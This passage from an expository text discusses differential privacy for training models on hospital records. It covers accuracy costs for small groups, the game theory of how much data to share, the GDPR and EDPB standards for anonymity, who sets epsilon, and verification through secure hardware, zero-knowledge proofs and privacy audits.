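Private fine-tuning did less damage. Ramesh and colleagues trained an existing six-billion-weight model on about 20,000 new articles, including 124 on AI products and related topics that its original training could have covered only slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims on those 124 topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% at ε = 16 and lowered it to 31.6% at ε = 8. The privately trained model kept what it had learned in its original training, but it apparently learned the style of the new articles without their content.

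The researchers also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. Only five facts were tested at each frequency, and a larger dataset with larger batches would reduce the number of repetitions needed. But a hospital that wants a language model to learn the treatment of a rare disease from a few dozen patient files should not expect private training to work.

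### Small groups

Privacy noise reduces accuracy more for small patient groups, much as it does for rare facts. Suppose the hospitals publish an average for each age group at ε = 1 with central noise. For a group of 5,000 patients, the noise is √2/5,000, or 0.0003. For 30 patients over 85, it is √2/30, or 0.047, about 170 times as large, so the figure for the oldest patients is much less reliable even though everyone has the same ε.

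The amount of noise at each training step is the same whoever is in the batch, but a group's signal grows with the number of its members, so noise obscures more of the signal from small groups. Clipping makes this worse by removing two thirds of what the record of Carla, the patient with a very rare form of the disease, could have contributed to training, while Anna's more typical record loses nothing.

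*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that private training lowered accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. For example, a gender classifier was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. The paper attributes the uneven loss to the combined effect of clipping and noise.

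In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions Under Differential Privacy* (2023), Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues dispute that the gap has to widen. They chose the best model design for private training instead of adding noise to a design meant for ordinary training. On standard fairness datasets, the differences between groups then more often shrank or barely changed. Part of the damage in earlier experiments may therefore come from poor design choices. But the differences can also shrink because a model has become worse for everyone, and a better design cannot give 30 patients the same statistical weight as 5,000.

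Patients who lose the most accuracy often have the most reason to want privacy, because a rare diagnosis is hard for a model to learn privately and makes the patient easy to identify. Recruiting more of these patients would help more than recruiting at random. If the hospitals found another 30 people over 85, they would halve the noise in that group's average, while another 30 middle-aged patients would make no visible difference to theirs. Both the legal requirement that data be "adequate" and the mathematics of noise favour recruiting more patients from small groups.

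### When two parties each add protection

The hospitals share a model, but each decides for itself how much to protect its data. Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2019), in *Together or Alone*, treat this as a game between two data holders. Each picks a level of protection p between 0 (none) and 1 (the maximum). The payoff for party n is

u_n = B_n × b(θ_n, Φ_n) − C_n × c(p_n).

θ_n is the error of the model the party could train alone, and Φ_n is the error of the joint model, which rises with either party's protection. The function b is the benefit of the improvement and is zero if the joint model is no better. The function c is the privacy loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as protection rises. B_n and C_n measure how much the party cares about accuracy and privacy.

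The two parties are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only its own protection. The simplest equilibrium is no collaboration. If one party protects its data completely, the joint model is no better than the one the other party could train alone. The other party then gains nothing by exposing its own data, so it protects that data completely too.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how easily two hospitals could end up there. Each would make 20% errors alone and 15% with full sharing, and the improvement for both is

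5 × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) percentage points.

Each hospital values a point of accuracy at 1 and full exposure of its data at 3, so its privacy loss is 3 × (1 − p), where p is its level of protection. If both share without protection, each gains 5 points of accuracy and loses 3 in privacy, for a net benefit of 2. If hospital 2 sets its protection at 0.5, hospital 1 gains at most 2.5 points of accuracy by sharing everything, which is less than the 3 it loses in privacy. Hospital 1 does better by withdrawing, and then hospital 2 has no reason to share either. Neither gains anything, although both would have preferred full sharing.

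Pejó and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when both parties care about privacy, and work out exact solutions for the case where only one does. To measure what protection costs, they define the

price of privacy = 1 − (total benefit in equilibrium) / (total benefit without protection).

If two hospitals together gain 10 points from joint training without privacy protection and 6 in equilibrium, the price is 0.4, the fraction of the gain they lose. At a price of 1, they together gain nothing over training alone.

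In practice, the hospitals don't know Φ. They could calculate it exactly only by pooling their data, which is what they are trying to avoid, so Pejó and colleagues suggest estimating it from each party's own records. An estimate that is too pessimistic could stop a worthwhile collaboration. The game also assumes that each party knows how much the other cares about privacy and that the two don't compete. The second assumption might not hold for two banks building a fraud detector, because each might care a good deal about how much the other gains.

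The game also leaves out the patients. C_n measures the harm a leak does to the hospital, which may care mainly about lawsuits and its reputation. If that harm is less than the harm to patients, the equilibrium will have too little protection. A hospital that fears its regulator could make the opposite mistake and refuse to join a project that most of its patients would support. Agreeing on one ε for the whole federation removes the incentive to add a little more protection than the others, but it ignores real differences between the hospitals.

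### What companies did after the GDPR

Engineers can measure in an experiment how much accuracy is lost to noise, but the effect of the legal limit is harder to observe because nobody can run the same company with and without the GDPR.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates how the GDPR affected the amount of data companies stored and the amount of computing they did. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare the provider's business customers in the EU with similar ones in the United States, before and after the law took effect in 2018. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference that opened up between them is the effect of the law.

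EU companies reduced the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to American companies. The researchers modelled companies as using data and computation together to produce information, and estimated that the change was equivalent to an average rise of 20% in the cost of data. They also found that data and computation were strong complements, meaning that a company with less of one has less use for more of the other. McKenna and colleagues found something similar for private training, where extra computation eventually achieves little without data from more people.

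A 26% fall in storage is a large effect for a law that sets no numerical limit, but it is weak evidence of how much worse anyone's models became. Stored data include invoices, backups and video as well as training sets, and most computing has nothing to do with machine learning. The companies may have deleted records they never needed, which is the purpose of data minimisation, or given up data that would have improved their products. Some American companies also have to follow the GDPR for their European customers, which would make the measured difference smaller than the law's actual effect.

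The comparison also can't show how each company's accuracy per record changed. If the learning curve for a bank's fraud detector was already flat, losing a quarter of its data would have barely reduced its accuracy. A small clinic with 300 patients, on the steep part of the curve, would have lost much more accuracy and had the most to gain from training with others.

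## Whether keeping to a budget satisfies the law, and who chooses the number

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If the hospitals' finished model is anonymous, meaning it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person, they can publish it, sell it or keep it indefinitely without needing a legal basis. A privacy budget limits what the model reveals about each patient, so the hospitals might hope that a small enough ε makes the model anonymous.

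Even then, the training would have to comply with the GDPR. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing of personal data. It needs a legal basis and, for health records, an Article 9 exception, and the minimisation rule still applies. The GDPR applies again whenever a doctor enters a new patient's details to get a prediction.

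### Updates that are personal for one hospital and anonymous for another

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Of the two, only the SRB could match the codes to people. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the SRB hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

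The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone. As Wery (2025) explains in *Pseudonymisation*, they can stop being personal for the recipient if it has no means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use. The likelihood of identification needn't be zero, but it has to be insignificant, for example because identification would be illegal or take a disproportionate amount of work.

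The SRB still had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the data were personal for the SRB. The hospitals should therefore tell patients who the recipients of the updates will be, even if no recipient could identify anyone from the updates.

The EDPB applies the judgment differently depending on whether a recipient acts on someone else's behalf or independently. Its reasoning suggests the following for an update from hospital 1.

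| Who receives the update | Whose ability to identify patients counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A company that averages updates on the hospitals' instructions | The hospitals' | Personal if it is personal for the hospitals, even if the company can't identify anyone |
| Hospital 2, which helps to run the project | Its own | Personal if it can reconstruct a record and match it to a patient |
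| An independent institute that uses the update for its own research | Its own | Possibly anonymous |

Suppose hospital 2 uses gradient inversion on a model update to recover the record of a 71-year-old with a blood pressure of 150. Thousands of people fit that description, but if the record also contains twenty laboratory values and the patient attends both hospitals, hospital 2 may be able to find her in its own files. The update would then be personal data for hospital 2. Secure aggregation and noise make such a match less likely.

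A clause in the hospitals' agreement that forbids gradient inversion would help only a little. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition, and thinks such a ban should only complement technical measures. It also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation to identify people, because motives change and a recipient can identify someone by accident.

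A recipient also cannot avoid the law by passing data along. If the independent institute is reasonably likely to send the update to a company that could identify patients, the update counts as personal data for both the institute and the company. Hospital 2 remains a joint controller of the training even if the other hospitals' updates are anonymous for it.

The EU's member states want to put much of this into the GDPR itself. The Council's October 2026 negotiating mandate keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But according to Cornelißen, it adds an Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. The data would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can identify those people. Anyone processing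 data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

The European Commission had wanted to change the definition of personal data and to decide for itself when pseudonymised data stop being personal. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that this would let the Commission set the scope of data protection law. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU instead asked the EDPB to specify the criteria. Article 25a is not yet law, and it would change little for the four hospitals. The company that averages their updates is a processor, so it would gain nothing from the article.

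### Three criteria for anonymity

The draft guidelines also update a set of tests from 2014. Data that pass all three can count as anonymous.

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person. A table with only one 24-year-old woman who has a very rare disease fails.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to other information about the same person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that probable matches count as well as certain ones.
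- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect her rights and interests, rely on the data in question, and go beyond what general knowledge or facts about the population would show.

Data that fail a test may still be anonymous, but the controller then has to examine whether the failure lets anyone single out a person. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

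The inference test matters most for the hospitals' model because a model usually contains parameters that express statistical relationships, not records that anyone could isolate or link, as the EDPB observed in its 2024 opinion on AI models.

Many inferences from a model are harmless under this test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and concludes that a new applicant is a bad risk. The conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but the old loan records are not, because he was never in them. Similarly, the hospitals' model can show that smokers are at high risk without becoming personal data about every smoker.

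Inferring that somebody was in the dataset is different. If the data come from a rowing club, anyone who learns that a person is in the dataset also learns that the person belongs to the club.

### Comparing results with and without one person

A controller deciding whether a conclusion about a patient comes from her own data would ideally trace how someone reached it, but this is often impossible with a neural network. Paragraph 71 of the draft guidelines therefore offers the alternative of producing the results twice, once from the full dataset and once without her data, to see whether the conclusion depends on her data.

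Footnote 43 puts this in symbols. D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without any of her data, and A is the anonymisation process. If an observer can infer something about her from A(D) in the same way as from A(D′), the inference comes from data about other people. (If the original data no longer exist, the controller can instead show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.)

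Differential privacy makes the same comparison but allows a difference limited by ε. The legal test has no ε, but "in the same way", read literally, would require an ε of 0, and the hospitals then couldn't learn anything from their data. Under another, less strict footnote, an inference counts if it leads to a significantly different belief, "on which an action could turn".

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover anyone it thinks more likely than not to have attended an HIV clinic, and it initially puts the probability for one woman at 40%. A model trained at ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 42.4%, which wouldn't change the insurer's decision. At ε = 1, the maximum is 64.4%, which could lead the insurer to refuse her. But if the insurer had started from 49%, even ε = 0.1 could take the probability past 50%. The result of a test based on actions therefore depends on the observer's prior belief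 and threshold for acting, neither of which affects ε.

Differential privacy also counts effects that don't matter under the legal test. A change in the model uses up budget even if it has no bearing on anyone's rights or interests. The legal test depends on what a particular recipient can realistically do, while differential privacy assumes an observer who may know every other record. If the hospitals publish their patients' exact average blood pressure, the result has no finite ε, because someone who knows 9,999 of the 10,000 readings could calculate the last one. Nobody is likely to know that many, so the average is probably anonymous in law. A small ε is therefore not a legal requirement for anonymity.

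The legal test uses a stricter unit of privacy than many published guarantees. D′ leaves out all of a person's data, so the matching unit is the person. An ε for each hospital visit, or for each sequence of text as in *VaultGemma*, covers only a single visit or sequence, and one person's data may include many.

The comparison in paragraph 71 is also hard to carry out. Training is partly random, so two models trained on identical data can differ. To separate a patient's influence from chance, the hospitals might have to train a hundred models with her data and a hundred without. Doing that for each of 10,000 patients would take about a million training runs. A mathematical proof of ε covers every patient at once, along with every other dataset the hospitals might have had.

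### Singling out as a mathematical problem

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim (2020), turns part of the legal idea into a formal definition. An attacker sees a published result and writes a description, such as "a woman born on 3 March 1941 with a potassium level of 4.7". The attacker succeeds if it fits exactly one record in the dataset.

Attackers can also succeed by luck. A description that fits one person in 10,000 will match exactly one of 10,000 random patients about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen nothing. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that a lucky guess would almost never work. If w is the probability that a random person fits the description, and there are n patients, a blind guess succeeds with probability at most nw. With 10,000 patients and a w of one in a billion, that limit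 is one in 100,000.

They proved that differential privacy prevents such attacks. Suppose the attacker saw a model trained without a certain patient. Any description based on it would fit her with a probability of at most w, because her record had no influence on it. Adding her record can raise that probability to at most e^ε × w + δ. Since the attacker could single out any of the n patients,

probability of singling someone out ≤ n × (e^ε × w + δ).

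In the example, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the limit is about one in 35,000 at ε = 1 and 3% at ε = 8. The value of δ matters just as much. Raising δ to 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1 raises the limit to 1%, nearly all of it due to δ. The formula assumes the patients are independent random draws from a population, so it does not directly cover relatives with similar records.

Cohen and Nissim also found that k-anonymity, a common alternative, fails their test. It requires every record to share its visible characteristics with at least k − 1 others, as when five patients share an age band and cancer type, but a fairly simple attack can still single people out. They also showed that exact counts that are each safe alone can allow singling out when someone combines enough of them. The hospitals therefore have to consider all their published results together, which is the purpose of a privacy budget.

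Cohen and Nissim treat protection against singling out as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. Their theorem is good evidence that differential privacy addresses a central legal concern, but it doesn't show that every model with a finite ε is anonymous.

### Does a small enough ε make a model anonymous?

The EDPB concluded in a 2024 opinion that trained models are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, through queries. A model designed to give out personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous under this test.

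The opinion lists differential privacy among the methods that authorities should consider, but no single method is conclusive. Authorities should also look at how the developer selected and filtered its data, how it tested the model and who has access to it. A model that only hospital staff can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download. If the developer's documents don't convince the authority, that may itself be a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

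Someone who thinks that a privacy budget can meet this standard could argue as follows.

1. If ε is small enough, nobody can learn much more about a patient from the model than from one trained without her data.
2. If nobody can learn much more about her in this way, the likelihood of obtaining her personal data from the model is insignificant.
3. If that likelihood is insignificant for every patient, the model is anonymous.

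So a model trained with a small enough ε is anonymous.

A small ε by definition limits what anyone can learn, but only for the data and computations it covers. It has to cover everything a patient contributed, at any hospital, and every model trained on that data. A model that is anonymous when the hospitals publish it might not be after they publish nine more, so they need to keep the total ε across all the models small.

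It is more doubtful that learning little implies an insignificant likelihood. Even if ε is tiny, an observer may be almost certain of a patient's diagnosis because a neighbour told them, but that knowledge doesn't come from the model, and the EDPB's own comparison excludes what an observer could have concluded without the patient's data. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has said how small ε must be. At ε = 0.1, the possible shift in an observer's beliefs looks insignificant, but ε = 8 allows near certainty, so at that level the guarantee alone does not support a claim of anonymity.

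The hospitals could still defend a model with ε = 8 by restricting access to it and showing that attacks fail. They would need evidence like Noor and colleagues' tests at that level, which extracted no planted details. But the EDPB cautions that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

The claim that an insignificant likelihood makes the model anonymous is the safest of the three because it is the EDPB's own standard, though the EDPB's opinions don't bind the Court of Justice. A model can also stop being anonymous. The EDPB expects the likelihood of identification to rise as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and thinks attacks will take less effort with AI agents. These changes don't weaken the bound that ε sets, which is a good reason to prefer a small ε to a record of failed attacks.

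The argument therefore works well for a total ε of around 0.1 per person and weakens steadily as ε grows. At ε = 1 it is reasonable but open to dispute. However, the hospitals may not be able to train a useful model on 10,000 patients at ε = 0.1, where their legal case would be easiest to make.

### Using privacy techniques to justify more collection

Anonymity can also limit the consequences of breaking the law. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB considers a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its use, and the earlier breach should not make that use unlawful. The hospitals might therefore be able to keep using their model, although an authority could still punish them for training it on 4,000 unnecessary records.

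This gives some force to the broader criticism in *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) that privacy techniques can encourage surveillance even when they work as intended. Many legal duties apply only to identifiable data, or to data that a company collects or possesses. Companies therefore have an incentive to use techniques that take data outside those rules, and then to collect data they would otherwise have left alone. The paper quotes the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who observed that Apple and Google first used differential privacy to gather data they had not gathered before, instead of applying it to datasets they already had.

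Private set intersection, one of the paper's main examples, could help the hospitals find duplicate patients, but it also lets companies join information from different parts of people's lives. An insurer could combine its customer list with shopping data to learn what its customers eat, without either company handing over its full dataset. Federated learning can train models on people's phones without their knowledge, and a company could argue that it never held their data. At least one American court has resisted that argument. In *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the court treated data on users' devices as in Apple's possession because the users could not control the processing.

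Yew and colleagues also point out that patterns learned from other people can make it easier to target someone who is not in the data. Differential privacy permits this by design. They propose that companies get an exemption for anonymised data only if they accept duties towards everyone their systems affect. They also suggest technical limits on which computations a company may run and how long it may use the data.

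A limit on what a model reveals doesn't settle whether the data should have been collected or used. Privacy techniques can still protect people, and some new collection may be justified. A phone company, for example, may have a good reason to learn which new words people type, and adding noise makes that safer. But under the GDPR, limiting what a model reveals doesn't make the training itself lawful. If a company can still keep the benefits of unlawful training by making the model anonymous, the penalty for the training has to be large enough to deter it.

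### Who chooses ε

Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB sets an ε, so the controller chooses it. Advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also gives no value. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the ICO tells organisations to check whether an attacker could learn about people from gradients, one participant's update or changes in the model over time and, if so, to combine federated learning with other protections.

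The ICO recommends testing at each stage whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody, could succeed. The ICO accepts that differential privacy can make results anonymous if the organisation adds enough noise and tunes the budget well, but warns against assuming that it will. A motivated intruder is a much weaker opponent than the observer in the definition of differential privacy, so a model with a fairly large ε could pass the test.

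In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which also does not prescribe one ε for every use. It presents a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top and factors such as data security and data collection further down. If the lower levels are weak, the top offers little protection. For example, training a model with ε = 0.1 does not protect patients if someone steals their original records.

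Without an official number, organisations could still learn from each other. For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had implemented differential privacy and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would describe their systems and choices. A patient group could then ask why one hospital network uses ε = 8 when another uses 2. But a registry could also make loose budgets look normal, because a hospital could defend ε = 8 by pointing to ten others that do the same. Entries would also have to state the unit of privacy, the period covered and δ, or readers would compare numbers that mean different things.

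A controller that publishes ε still chooses its value. The controller gains from a more accurate model, while patients suffer most of the harm from a leak, so the controller has a reason to choose a larger ε than patients would want. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when a regulator sets the limit instead.

Their game has a company that builds a model, a regulator for privacy and a regulator for fairness. The privacy regulator can impose a fine in proportion to the excess:

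fine = C × (estimated ε − permitted ε), or zero if the model is within the limit.

The company tries to minimise its model's error plus the fines it pays. Suppose each extra unit of ε reduces the model's error rate by 0.5 percentage points. If the company considers the fine for that unit as bad as 0.2 points of error, it will break the limit and pay. If it considers the fine as bad as 0.6 points, it will comply. A very large fine would also make the company comply, but it might lead the company not to build the model at all.

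In the simulations without fines, companies first met the regulators' limits and then broke at least one of them to improve their models. With fines, the results depended on whether the company or the regulators chose first. Yaghini and colleagues compared the two orders on a task of classifying people's gender from photographs. When the regulators chose first, ε was 4.0 lower on average, which reduces the largest possible shift in an observer's odds by a factor of about 55. Differences in how the models treated different groups were also slightly smaller, by 0.02. But the models were about five percentage points less accurate and answered about five percentage points fewer of the questions put to them.

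The figure of 4.0 comes from a simulation of one task, so it doesn't predict what a real regulator would achieve. The game also assumes that the regulator can estimate the company's ε, which Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge is nearly impossible from the outside. Their regulators instead train their own models on similar data. Photographs of faces are easy to find, but a regulator that wanted records of a rare disease would probably have to ask the hospitals for them.

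The general lesson about timing is more convincing. In the EU, the controller usually chooses ε and an authority examines the result later, if at all. This resembles the game in which the company moves first. The GDPR requires a controller to consult the authority beforehand only if the controller's own assessment finds that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. By the time an authority objects to a finished model, the hospitals have already paid for the training and doctors may depend on it.

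A regulator could act first without setting a single ε for all uses. For models trained on hospital records, it could require the person as the unit of privacy, fix a maximum δ, and cap the total ε over a stated period. It could derive that cap from how far it would let an observer's odds shift, as Pathiraja and Reiter suggest. The cap would probably need exceptions, because noise reduces accuracy most for patients with a rare disease, and some of them might prefer a larger ε to a model that cannot recognise their illness.

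## Checking and enforcing the limits

The European Health Data Space, set up by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, lets researchers and companies apply to reuse health data that others hold. Public bodies in the member states, called health data access bodies, will decide on the applications. A company that wanted to train a model on the four hospitals' records would ask one of these bodies for a **data permit** before training began.

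### The data permit

The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the company to describe which data it wants, what it will do with them and what benefit it expects. The access body then decides whether the data are necessary, adequate and proportionate for that purpose. It normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. If anonymised data would be enough, the company gets only those. Otherwise it gets records with codes in place of names, and the access body or another trusted party keeps the key.

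The access body, which doesn't profit from the model, judges how much data is necessary. But before training there is no learning curve, so if the company asks for all 10,000 records, the access body will have little evidence that 6,000 would be enough. It could get some by granting access in stages. The regulation lets users request changes to a permit, so the company could start with 2,000 records, measure how quickly the model improves, and justify each further batch.

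Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits the body has already issued. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more.

The company works on the records inside a **secure processing environment**, a closed computer system that only people named in the permit may enter and that logs what they do. It never receives a copy of the records. Before the company downloads anything, the access body must check that the download contains no personal data. The company can therefore download a trained model only if the model is anonymous.

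TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project preparing for the new system, has published non-binding advice on this check. Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026), in *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation*, make the access body ultimately responsible for ensuring that an exported model doesn't leak personal information. They accept that large models can be difficult to assess directly. In that case, they say, the company should train on anonymised data or use protective methods, in particular differential privacy. In their advice on models, they recommend calibrating the privacy budget carefully but give no value for ε.

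The project's technical experts are less confident that the check is feasible. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) point out in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* that the regulation sets no method for it. They think it ranges from straightforward for totals over many patients to "outright impossible" for complex mixtures of data. Checking everything would take experts in every field of health research. They would rather train researchers, give them automated tools, and store every export so that someone can examine it if suspicions arise. That may be good enough for a table in a journal article, but if a company has published a model that memorised patients' records, a later examination comes too late to protect those patients.

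Federated learning makes checking even harder. The regulation's recital 80 recommends computing on data where they are stored, but according to Health-RI, a Dutch health data organisation, the regulation does not explain how. If each of the four hospitals has its own secure environment and training takes 500 rounds, 2,000 updates will leave those environments. If each update counts as a download, there would be too many to review by hand, and a reviewer couldn't tell from a long list of weights whether it contained a patient's data. So the access body would need evidence about the program that produced the updates.

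These rules will apply from 26 March 2029, and to some kinds of data only from 26 March 2031. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements for secure environments.

### Impact assessments and contracts

The permit is for people who want data that somebody else holds. When each hospital trains on its own patients' records, the main advance check is likely to be a **data protection impact assessment**. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, as large-scale use of health data usually does. The hospitals have to describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The learning curve and performance target belong in this document, along with ε, δ and the unit of privacy. However, the hospitals write the assessment themselves, and an authority may never read it unless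 something goes wrong.

The agreement between joint controllers can settle who does this work. The EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation on MyHealth@EU* (2026), which concern a network for exchanging patients' files across borders, list impact assessments and contact with authorities among the matters such an agreement can cover. For model training, the agreement should also set how much noise each hospital adds, who keeps the privacy ledger, and what happens when a hospital leaves.

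A contract helps only if the other parties can detect a breach. Suppose four hospitals have each promised to add a quarter of the noise needed for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If one of them adds none, the model becomes slightly more accurate and the true ε rises to about 1.16. If three add none, it rises to about 2. Under secure aggregation, nobody sees the individual updates, and even someone who saw them couldn't reliably tell noise from an unusual gradient.

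### Proving that the noise was added

One remedy is hardware that can show which program it is running. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) presents Citadel++, a system for dataset owners who want to protect their records and a company that wants to keep its model and training code secret. Because nobody outside the company may read the code, it could secretly leak patients' data.

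The hospitals encrypt their records and upload them to a cloud. They release the keys only after the cloud's trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of its processors, have produced signed proof that they are running the published Citadel++ software. The company's code then computes gradients in a sandbox that has no internet connection and resets at every step, so the code can't send records out or store them for later.

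A separate component generates random masks that add up to the required Gaussian noise, and one mask is added to each hospital's gradient. Each masked gradient looks random, but their sum has the same noise as if one trusted party had added it. The hospitals never see the masks, so even three of them working together can't subtract any noise. The component also adds up the privacy loss and stops training once the privacy budget is used up. Nobody can restart training without the hospitals, because the system discards their keys after handing them to the training components.

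The sandbox slowed each step by 44% for a very small network, 9% for a larger one and 3.6% for a language model, all with batches of 64. The hospitals' model would probably be near the top of that range, but its steps are so short that the hospitals would hardly notice the delay. The hardware should concern them more, because Chen and colleagues leave physical attacks and side effects such as timing, a known weakness of these environments, out of their analysis. The signed proof shows only that the published program is running, not that the program is free of mistakes. The guarantee covers single data items, so a patient with ten rows in the table needs the same correction as before.

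*ExclaveFL* (2024) describes a related design in which participants store the signed statements in a ledger, where an authority could check them long after training. The design slowed realistic models by at most 9%.

Hospitals that don't want their records in a cloud, even encrypted, could run the company's software on their own machines. That software would see the raw data, so *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the checks into the chips that do the training.

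1. The training program may compute anything it likes, but the chip marks the results as sensitive.
2. Only a special instruction that adds noise can change the mark. Software controlled by the hospital supplies the noise.
3. A second instruction checks that the data that went through the first one stayed within the clipping limit, and adds one to a counter.
4. The hospital's software multiplies the counter by the privacy loss per round and lets nothing leave once the total would exceed the budget.

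If the privacy budget is ε = 1 and each round uses 0.05 of it, the company gets at most 20 rounds. It could put patients' raw records through the noise instruction, but that would waste budget because the noise would still hide the records.

The basic version clips each hospital's update as a whole, which doesn't work for a federation of four hospitals. An extended version can clip each record's gradient and ensures that the program samples records at random, which allows more rounds for the same privacy budget. In simulations of four chip designs, DataGuard slowed training by less than 0.3% and enlarged the chip by less than 0.01%. These overheads are very small, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a manufactured chip.

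DataGuard protects a hospital from the company but not from another hospital. Sanjaya and colleagues trust each machine's owner, main software and source of noise, so a dishonest owner could supply zeros instead of noise. Each machine also adds all the noise its own data need, and this institutional noise reduces accuracy.

A **zero-knowledge proof** is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it requires no trusted chip. A hospital first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes its dataset without disclosing it. The hospital then proves that it computed the model from that dataset with the promised sampling, clipping and noise.

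The randomness is the difficult part to check. If the hospital chose its own noise, it could pick numbers close to zero, and if the verifier chose the noise, it could subtract it. Both therefore contribute random numbers, combined so that neither controls the noise and the verifier can't see it. In *Confidential-DPproof* (2024), Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues used this approach to certify an image classifier at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which took about 100 hours. Four hospitals that train one small model a year could accept that, but it would be too slow for a developer of large language models.

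The value of such a proof also depends on the records behind the commitment. A hospital could commit to records of invented patients, or secretly train a second model on the real ones. None of these methods checks whether the records were necessary.

### Auditing a finished model

Someone who has no proof about the training can still test the result. A **privacy audit** is a membership inference attack on records that the auditor planted. In the simplest version, the auditor invents a very unusual patient, trains many models with her record and equally many without it, and lets an attack guess which are which. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do. Turning that limit around gives

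ε ≥ ln((share flagged among models with the record − δ) / share flagged among models without it).

Suppose the attack flags 300 of 1,000 models trained with the record and 50 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio is 6, so the estimate of ε, ignoring δ, is ln 6, or about 1.8. Allowing for chance, the 95% confidence lower bound is about 1.4. If the hospitals had claimed ε = 1, the claim would almost certainly be false.

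Audits have caught mistakes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of private training whose developers reported ε = 0.21. The audit showed that the true value was at least 2.79. The developers had a mathematical proof, but it didn't apply to their program because the code had a bug.

Training thousands of models is too expensive for most auditors. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many planted records in a single model instead. The auditor flips a coin for each record to decide whether to include it, and afterwards guesses the results of the coin flips, skipping the doubtful ones. If the training satisfies ε with a negligible δ, each guess is right with a probability of at most

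e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

A hospital that suspects its partners could check on them by adding invented patients to its own records and testing the finished model. The model would learn a few false patterns from these patients, so the agreement should set how many each hospital may add.

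An audit whose attacks fail is much harder to interpret than one whose attacks succeed. An audit tries only particular attacks on particular records, but the definition of ε covers every possible attack and dataset. A failed attack, like those on Noor and colleagues' private models, gives a lower bound on ε near zero, but the true ε could still be very large if the attack was weak. An auditor who sees only the final model also has less information than a server that saw every update.

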